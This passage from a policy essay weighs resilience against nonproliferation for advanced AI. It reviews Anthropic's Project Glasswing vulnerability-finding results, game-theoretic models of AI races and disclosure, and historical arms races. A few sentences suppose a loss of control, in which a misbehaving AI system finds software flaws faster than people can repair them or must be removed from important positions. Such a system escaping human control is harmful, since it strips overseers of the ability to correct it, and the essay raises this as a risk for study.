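The last element matters most. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove much suspicion. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American officials still doubt it. Keeping pace is also difficult. If neither government can measure the other's AI accurately, each will want to be slightly ahead to allow for error, and this will lead to a race.

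### Lowering the reward for attacking first

The plan uses the same logic as the secure second strike. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it absorbed the attack, it would lose *L*. If it attacked first, it would lose *K*, because the rival would hit back with whatever survived. If the state loses nothing in peace, waiting has an expected loss of *pL*, so attacking first has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *K*/*L*. If *L* is 10 and *K* is 4, a state that cared only about these losses would attack once it put the probability above 40%.

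If the state spreads its AI work across many sites and keeps spare capacity, it might lose only 5 in an attack. Attacking first would then make sense only if the chance of being attacked were above 80%. If its rival takes the same precautions, a first strike does less damage and the retaliation is worse, so *K* rises. Once *K* is as large as *L*, attacking first never makes sense. These invented numbers illustrate how resilience could reduce the incentive to strike first in a crisis.

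Resilience works best against the fear of a surprise attack and does less to discourage a preventive attack. Protecting the leader's data centres makes such an attack less likely to succeed, but it also takes away the weaker state's last means of stopping the leader. Here Mazarr relies on his forecast that progress will be gradual, in which case the weaker state can keep up in the fields that matter and protect itself in the others.

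### Hidden data centres

Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions and well informed about China's projects, but also to hide and disperse its own data centres. These aims conflict if China does the same, because each government would be trying to find what the other was hiding. Inspectors would also need to see the hidden data centres. A government could easily promise in public not to attack, but its promise not to build a dangerous system would mean little if nobody knew where its developers worked.

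Nuclear submarines offer a partial model for combining openness with security. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile submarines in port without knowing where they were at sea. A data centre can't move, so a single inspection gives a rival the location it would need for an attack. Katzke and Futerman warned that concealment may not work anyway. Dispersal and spare capacity fit better with inspection, because they still offer some protection after a rival has learned where the data centres are.

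### Adapting before a capability spreads

Other researchers argue for resilience without relying on a theory of war between great powers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. A government can try to control which AI capabilities exist and who gets them, or it can accept that they will spread and change the rest of society so that they do less damage. The paper calls the second approach adaptation. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

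Falling costs make AI capabilities harder to control. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, regulators would have to watch ever smaller groups, and eventually perhaps individuals.

Bernardi and colleagues write that a society can still make a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. If terrorists use AI to attack a power grid, the first might mean better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them across borders. The second might mean using AI to find and repair weaknesses in the grid's software, and the third would include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Governments must also keep looking for new risks and checking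 whether their defences work. Responses can be slow even when people know the danger. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the period between learning that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. She objects to the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* that would keep such AI away from terrorists indefinitely, though she takes no position on MAIM. A limit on the most advanced systems can follow the frontier as it moves, but a limit on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more computers every year. She compares the second kind of limit to nuclear controls in a world where a bomb needed less uranium each year, until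 inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a capability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biological work. The buffer helps only if people use it to build defences. If a capability will spread in a year and the defences take three years to build, a six-month delay still leaves a gap of 18 months. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens.

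### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner, who would accept delays that gain time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they want policymakers to reject nonproliferation as a strategy. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and think that restricting it to a few organisations usually weakens a society's defences.

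One argument for resilience is that a harmful request to a model often looks the same as a harmless one. A criminal trying to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask only for a persuasive email, as an advertiser might. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. Another argument is that nonproliferation depends on a few barriers holding. If someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model, a society that relied on those barriers has little else to protect it. When development is concentrated, many products also rely on the same few models, so one flaw can affect them all.

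Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures by how well they would work if their forecast were wrong. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help in any future. But they admit that some of their other proposals, including open model releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would put more conditions on openness, with developers publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

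Slow adoption of AI protects better against job losses than against cyberattacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Defenders often do have to wait. A hospital, for example, has to find money, train staff and test new software before it can use AI to protect itself, while a criminal can start using a model the day it comes out.

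Narayanan and Kapoor still think that AI can favour defenders in cybersecurity. Defenders can examine their own code before they release it, and they have better access to their systems than outsiders do. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years and have been free for anyone to use, and they became standard tools of defence. But teenagers could take down major websites for a period in the early internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect another difficult transition.

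### The head start for Mythos

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and kept it from the public because the company did not yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote the same day that the restriction sounded necessary.

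Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, states that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many companies build on, but most of the flaws that entered that process did not reach the end of it.

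| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 75 |

Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of fixes. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the flaws were still within that period. Some fixes appear without an announcement, so Anthropic's count was probably too low. And the maintainers, many of them volunteers, had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did much better, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a different Anthropic model that was already on sale.

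If the 90-day period had been the main problem, many more fixes should have appeared by the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found few. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities in open-source software but marked only 217 as fixed. The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

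The headline number from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, makes the project look worse than it was. Mozilla alone made more fixes than the 217 in Anthropic's record, so that record leaves out much of what the partners repaired in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. It took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, though it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. But nobody has shown that most of the open-source findings led to a repair, and the slow growth since September is hard to explain away.

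The size of the partners' head start is also disputed. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic released too little detail for anyone to check. Anthropic says that publishing the details would expose users before the fixes were ready. It reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated multi-stage attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. That is some evidence that Mythos was better at carrying out attacks, but it does not settle whether it was much better at finding flaws.

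The planned head start was short in any case. In late May, TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reported that Anthropic intended to release Mythos "in the coming weeks", which implied a lead of two or three months. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported that Google had already confirmed that attackers had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Thousands of findings were still open in November, so the buffer, in Toner's terms, was too short for the repairs.

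Publishing a fix may increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, told TechTarget that a new patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for exploiting the flaw it repairs. A head start therefore has to last until ordinary users have updated their software.

### Left outside

The partners Anthropic named at launch were all American, and most were large technology companies. Their software runs in much of the world, so their repairs also protect people who never had access to Mythos. But a school or a small-town water company can't rely on Apple to find weaknesses in its own network. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that still lack protection. Anthropic later widened access, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges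 that millions of organisations remain vulnerable and promises to move gradually from finding flaws to getting repairs into use.

Anthropic planned to bring in more partners with the help of the United States and allied governments, which left China out. Once a patch is published, it protects Chinese users who install it. Until then, Anthropic and its partners hold a list of weaknesses in software that China also uses, which could be used for spying as well as repairs. Chinese officials would have to trust that nobody had passed the list to American intelligence. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across the industry and the American government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, and that it alarmed both Beijing and Washington. Anthropic meant the restriction as a defensive measure, but it also gave China a reason to build a similar model of its own.

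### If the advance is sudden

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts a profound jump in AI capabilities within two to ten years and denies that advanced AI will spread slowly. An essay in RAND's *Research and Commentary* compares AGI with nuclear weapons and argues that governments will not have the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had, and may need to build their security arrangements before AGI arrives.

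Uneven progress is less reassuring than Mazarr suggests. An AI system could improve slowly at most tasks and remain mediocre at them, yet still threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it suddenly became very good at finding submarines. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold would change his analysis, and that even the belief that one existed might lead leaders to act rashly. He replies that his plan has "shock absorbers" for such moments.

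Some defences would work however fast AI advances. Backup generators, dispersed missiles and stockpiles of masks are useful even if nobody predicted the attack. Measures that depend on seeing a new capability and then responding would fail first, including most of the adaptation that Bernardi and Toner describe. Toner says she would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore a reason to pay for general defences early, before anyone knows which ones will be needed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes this approach, proposing that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

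Governments are bad at spending on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. They think American government has become too slow at ordinary policymaking, which makes emergency powers tempting. This weakens their case for resilience, because a policy that requires unusually competent government may not happen in time, even if it is the right one.

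### Harms that a society cannot absorb

A hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths from an engineered virus are permanent. Vaccines can also arrive too late to stop the spread. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccines reached the public that December. A more lethal virus could kill a great many people in 11 months.

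Resilience against pathogens therefore has to begin before anyone releases one. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. Toner adds broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, better disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. These measures are worth having even if AI never helps a terrorist, because they would also help against natural epidemics. But checks on DNA orders work only if nearly all suppliers make them, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't. For the worst pathogens, preparing to absorb the harm would be a poor substitute for preventing people from getting the means to cause it.

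Advocates of resilience disagree more sharply about loss of control. Toner does not expect adaptation to help much against machines more capable than people, because nobody has experience with that kind of problem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative, and think that secure infrastructure would also limit what a misbehaving system could do. That is plausible if the system needs to break into a bank or a power station, but much less so if it can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing harmful AI systems from important positions, much as regulators break up monopolies, but this works only while people still have the power to do it.

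Mazarr sensibly includes alignment and control research in his resilience programme, but that research aims to prevent a loss of control, not to help society recover from one. If a superintelligence could do irreversible harm, some limit on building it would still be necessary, and the Resilient Equilibrium contains none. Its promise not to attack would even protect a reckless project in the other country. MAIM's supporters can fairly ask what Mazarr would do if China were about to lose control of such a system and ignored every warning.

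### Shelters and shields

During the Cold War, people worried about defences that protected society from retaliation, such as missile defences and mass shelters, rather than those that protected the weapons that would retaliate. In the calculation above, an imperfect missile defence might reduce the harm from a full attack only from 10 to 8. It would work far better against the few missiles that survived a first strike, so the harm from attacking first might fall from 4 to 1. Although the state had added only defences, it would then have reason to attack if it put the chance of being attacked above 12.5%, instead of 40%.

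The two governments disagreed about this at first. When the American defence secretary Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 to limit missile defences, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offence was not. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Later in the 1970s Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, saw Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as a sign that Moscow thought it could survive and win a nuclear war. When President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called it an attempt to disarm his country.

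Switzerland built shelters for almost its whole population without alarming other states, because it had no missiles to launch while its people sheltered. The United States and China have missiles and large cyber forces. A Chinese planner who saw the United States secure its power grid, disperse its data centres and train its population might reasonably wonder whether it was preparing to attack. Frelinger and Mueller pair resilience with new means of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces, which would make American intentions harder to judge.

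Much of the resilience programme is more clearly defensive than a missile shield. Safer hospital software would do little to protect Americans from nuclear retaliation, and a stock of masks is useful in any bad winter. Vaccines could raise more suspicion, because a state that had secretly protected its own people against an engineered virus could release that virus at less risk to itself. Sharing such defences with the rival would remove most of the suspicion and much of the advantage. A government could share many vaccines and software patches, but not the location of a hidden data centre.

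AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes, more ambitiously, that advanced AI could help states build weapons that each side can verify are useful only for defence, without learning how they work. But it predicts that such systems will come last, after secure software, reliable verification and a great expansion of manufacturing. Until then, a government that wants its defences to reassure a rival will have to let the rival see some of them.

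## Does knowing a rival's progress slow a race or speed it up?

A state may reassure a rival by revealing its defences but alarm it by revealing how advanced its AI is. A state that learns its rival is only a few weeks behind has a reason to skip safety tests, but if it has to guess, it might overestimate its rival and race against a threat that does not exist. Researchers have used several models to compare these dangers, and the arms races of the twentieth century offer a rough check on the results.

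### A model in which ignorance is safer

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

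A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower reason to overtake, so it chooses *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*.

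For example, suppose enmity is 0.8. If the leader is ahead by 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.15, and winning at that level is worth no more to the follower than losing (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15). If the leader is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the risk of disaster rises to 87.5%.

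When each team knows only its own capability, it can't respond to the size of the gap. In a two-team race, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. A weaker team takes more risks because it is more likely to be behind. The table compares two pairs of teams, again with an enmity of 0.8.

| Capabilities of leader and follower | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if each knows both |
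|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| 3.0 and 2.9 | 0% | 87.5% |

Disclosure makes a weak leader safer when it learns that its rivals are far behind, but it makes a strong leader reckless when it learns that a rival is close. Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation arises. If teams keep their capabilities private, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, which means that every team is weak. If capabilities are public, a disaster requires only that the top two teams are close. Both situations become rarer as capabilities vary more widely, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster.

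The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to all possible pairs of capabilities. A high *µ* means that who wins depends much more on capability than on corner-cutting.

| *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

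Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other. Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. But a government already knows how good its own AI is and can only choose whether to tell its rival, so the last two columns matter most, and there the conclusion is weaker. When corner-cutting matters a great deal and enmity is moderate, as in the first row, disclosure makes the race safer, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by damaging trust, an effect their model does not include.

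### How decisive the race is

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Research is rarely so predictable, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, Journal of Conflict Resolution) adds luck to a model of a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

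In the model, decisiveness means how reliably a small lead in the race produces victory, which is different from a decisive advantage. Enmity represents how much a state loses if its rival wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can be surer that cutting corners will gain it something. As in the earlier model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut corners to win. The second effect can outweigh the first only when the race is highly decisive. With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is somewhat above it.

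The reason is that as luck plays a larger part in who wins, a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. Two well-matched states then gain little by making one, so both quickly become more careful. Secrecy slows this improvement because a state that knows that it is weak but not how strong its rival is still expects to be behind, and keeps taking risks to catch up.

Disclosure need not do much harm, even in a very decisive race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the better performer always wins, and at these same settings its formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not the two sides know each other's capabilities. Disclosure does much more harm when capability matters more, as the rows with a *µ* of 4 show.

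Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to rise as researchers become surer of what it takes to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had no clear reward. By 1942 the Americans and British knew enough to forecast when they would finish, and they spent far more money on finishing sooner. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype about rapid progress could itself make a race more dangerous. Developers who now expect AI to automate its own research within a few years presumably think the race is much more decisive. If they are right, the case for telling a close rival everything is weaker than it was in 2023.

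AI also differs from the basic model in that the loser's system, not just the winner's, may be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which both states' precautions affect the risk of disaster. In that version, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the race becomes more dangerous whatever the two sides know about each other.

### How people play against a visible rival

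These models assume that states calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead analyses the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

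A player who won or tied could lose all of its earnings from the game in a setback if it had chosen unsafe development. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had made that choice, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference.

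They then looked for other patterns and found that when a player was level with its rival and had just played safe, its odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It narrowly reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another.

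Every player could see the rival's position, earnings, accumulated risk and last move, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding this information would have made the players safer. It does suggest that the effect of openness depends on what is revealed. A developer may skip safety tests after learning that a competitor has skipped them, but become more cautious after learning that the competitor is taking precautions. A model based only on capability does not capture that difference. The players were not government officials, though, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI disaster could hurt everyone, which might make leaders more careful than the players were.

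### When rivals can react

Both *Racing to the Precipice* and the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues treat safety as a single choice. They also leave out three things that would matter a great deal between the United States and China:

- **Inspection.** The states learn each other's capabilities accurately and at no cost. Real governments have to rely on spies, tests or inspectors, any of which can be wrong or reveal more than progress.
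- **Bargaining.** Neither state can offer to slow down if the other does, or demand information in return for its own.
- **War.** A state that learns it is far behind accepts defeat. In the scenarios that worry Katzke and Futerman, that state has the strongest reason to attack.

Because the analysis leaves out war, it may understate the danger of disclosure when one state is far ahead. It also leaves out bargaining, and so may overstate the danger when the gap is narrow, since two states that could see they were level might agree to slow down instead of skimping on safety.

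In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study rivals that can watch and respond to each other over time. They model companies, but think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. In one model, two developers choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. Whenever the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

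Each developer may keep to the pace of safety research if it expects its rival to start racing on seeing it go faster. Secrecy weakens this threat. A developer that can hide its progress for a time *L* can race at top speed and gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts, where *g* is the pace of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If safety research moves at half of top speed, six months of secrecy produce a lead equal to three months of work at top speed.

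Whether that lead is worth having depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose a year at top speed would raise a developer's own profits by about half and cut its rival's by about a quarter, safety research moves at half of top speed, and both developers discount future profits at 15% a year. Their formulas then give these limits:

| Annual rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest period of secrecy that mutual restraint can survive |
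|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 8 months |
| 10% | About 40 months |
| 20% or more | Any length |

When the danger is slight, developers race even if they can see each other clearly, and when it is great, they can keep holding back under any amount of secrecy. Between these extremes, Fudenberg and Koh think outside evaluators who can see a company's unreleased models could help by shortening the delay. In this model, a state learns whether its rival is still holding back, rather than how much it can gain by cutting corners, as in the two earlier models.

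This also fits the trust dilemma described by Katzke and Futerman, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show it too. If a government announces its progress to a close rival and the two have no understanding about slowing down, the announcement may only make both hurry. The same announcement could support an agreement to hold back, because a government that broke it would expect its rival to notice.

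The other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less encouraging about partial transparency. In this model, a developer that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is usually long, stopping first brings little benefit, and both developers may race until disaster strikes. If the delay is shorter, each developer is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

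How much this matters depends on trust, meaning how likely each developer thinks the other is to behave rationally instead of racing regardless. In a simplified version of the model, in which the developers would prefer to stop together from the beginning, disaster is certain if trust is low. If trust is moderate, better monitoring can first make an early stop impossible, because the developers lose little by waiting, and then make it possible again once they get news of each other quickly enough. Two governments that improved their monitoring of each other only slightly could therefore make matters worse.

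News of a rival's progress also shows what is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that are unsure whether superintelligence can be built. In its model, moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense, because neither side knows whether racing could produce superintelligence. A state that demonstrates a breakthrough removes some of that uncertainty for everyone, even if it reveals nothing about its methods.

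### The bomber and missile gaps

During the 1950s the Soviet Union hid most of its military programmes, and American officials had to guess at their size. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, new long-range bombers reportedly flew past the spectators, circled out of sight and flew past again, so that foreign observers counted some of them twice. American intelligence then predicted a Soviet bomber fleet several times larger than the one the Soviet Union built. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American officials also overestimated how many intercontinental missiles it would build.

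| Soviet weapon | American prediction | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, about 1960 | Up to 800, predicted in the mid-1950s | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1961 | 140 to 200, predicted in early 1960 | 4 |

The mistakes were expensive. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, largely to build bombers faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American total at over 1,000 by 1965.

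Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete and would give way to Soviet demands. Instead they raced to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by proving how many missiles it really had.

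This is good evidence that secrecy can speed up a race, but it doesn't fit their model neatly. In the model, states that cannot see each other's capabilities still know the true range in which those capabilities could fall, and nobody bluffs. The Americans had the range wrong, partly because Khrushchev misled them. The missile race was also mostly a contest over the number of missiles, whereas the model describes a race to be first with a new technology.

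The model fits less well with what happened when the truth came out. Spy planes had largely disproved the bomber gap by the end of the 1950s, and satellite photographs disproved the missile gap in 1961. That October, the American government announced that it was well ahead. Both sides now knew that they were far apart, so according to the model both should have eased off. But the United States kept building missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of intercontinental ones, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A wide gap gives a state in the model a reason to give up because the state can't increase its capability, but the Soviet Union had a reason to try harder because it could build more missiles.

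Khrushchev also had a reason to hide his weakness. Proof that he had only four intercontinental missiles would have calmed the Americans if they were merely afraid, but it would have shown them that he could do little to retaliate if they attacked. A state can more easily be open about its capability if it is strong, or if it can survive others knowing that it is weak.

The Manhattan Project was another race against a rival that was barely competing. The United States began it partly because it feared a German bomb. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the danger seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would not have helped if he had known Germany would fail. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on moral grounds. Better information might have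 prevented the race at the start, but it made almost no difference once thousands of people were at work.

Sputnik shows a disclosure speeding up a race. Each side knew the other was working on a satellite, but Eisenhower had not treated the American project as urgent. The Soviet launch changed that, and the United States put a satellite into orbit less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race among its neighbours. Those neighbours had little ability to build a bomb, however, so they might not have raced even if they had known. The researchers chose both cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that the model can describe real events, but not how often it does.

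### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany knew far more about each other's fleets than the superpowers knew about each other's missiles in the 1950s. German laws set out how many battleships the navy would have and when it would replace them. Both parliaments debated their naval budgets in public, and battleships under construction were hard to hide. This knowledge did not stop the race. From 1898 Germany passed a series of laws to enlarge its navy. A 1908 law raised the building rate to four large warships a year, and Britain built more in response.

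Openness did not help much because the British and German governments disliked what they learned. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain afraid to fight it. Britain depended on imported food and thought its survival required clear superiority at sea. An accurate count of German ships confirmed that Germany was challenging that superiority. In Jervis's terms, Britain could learn from the count what Germany was building, but not whether Germany was acting out of fear or ambition.

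The competition was also unusually close. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much faster and better armed than older ones that it made them nearly obsolete. Britain had a huge lead in the older ships, but both countries now had to build the new kind almost from scratch. This resembles the narrow gap in *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing the rival's position makes both sides compete harder.

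In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty suspected that Germany was building warships faster than its published programme allowed. It had learned that German yards were receiving orders before the Reichstag had voted the money, and that the arms manufacturer Krupp had expanded its capacity to make guns and their mountings. These usually took longer to make than the hull, so a country that stockpiled them could finish its ships early. In March 1909 the British government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Tirpitz insisted that Germany would have 13, and not before that autumn.

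| Date | British fear in 1909 | Tirpitz's figure | Actual German dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1912 | 17 | Fewer than 13 | 9 |
| End of 1912 | – | 13 | 13 |

The early orders were real, but Tirpitz had told the truth about the number of ships. Few people in Britain believed him. The government had planned to build four dreadnoughts that year, and four more if they proved necessary. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", it built all eight.

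The British fear was close to the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that a rival would build a lead while it could hide its work. So much about the German navy was public that Britain was uncertain about only perhaps a year of construction and a few ships. But Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was so small that a few hidden ships could have removed it. The United States and China would face a similar difficulty if they disclosed most of their AI capabilities while only months apart, since a single secret model might change who was ahead.

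The race did ease before the war. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany and would lay down two extra ships for every one Germany added to its programme. Early in 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. That looks like the effect Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, in which a state competes less when it sees that it is well behind. But Germany was also moving money to its army because it feared a land war against France and Russia, so it might have slowed its shipbuilding anyway.

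In 1909 Britain suggested that British and German naval attachés, the officers posted to their countries' embassies, should visit each other's shipyards to check how far construction had got. The two governments discussed exchanging information until 1911 but never agreed. Britain feared that Germany planned to build extra ships in secret. Without visits, it could not rule this out from the published German programme, because a government with such a plan would have published the same programme.

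## Can states inspect each other without giving away their secrets?

The shipyard visits that Britain suggested in 1909 might have shown that Germany was not building extra dreadnoughts, but they could also have let each navy study the other's newest ships. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons.

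They don't think fear of cheating is a sufficient explanation. A state can prove that it is keeping a promise by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn other secrets.

### How much openness an agreement needs

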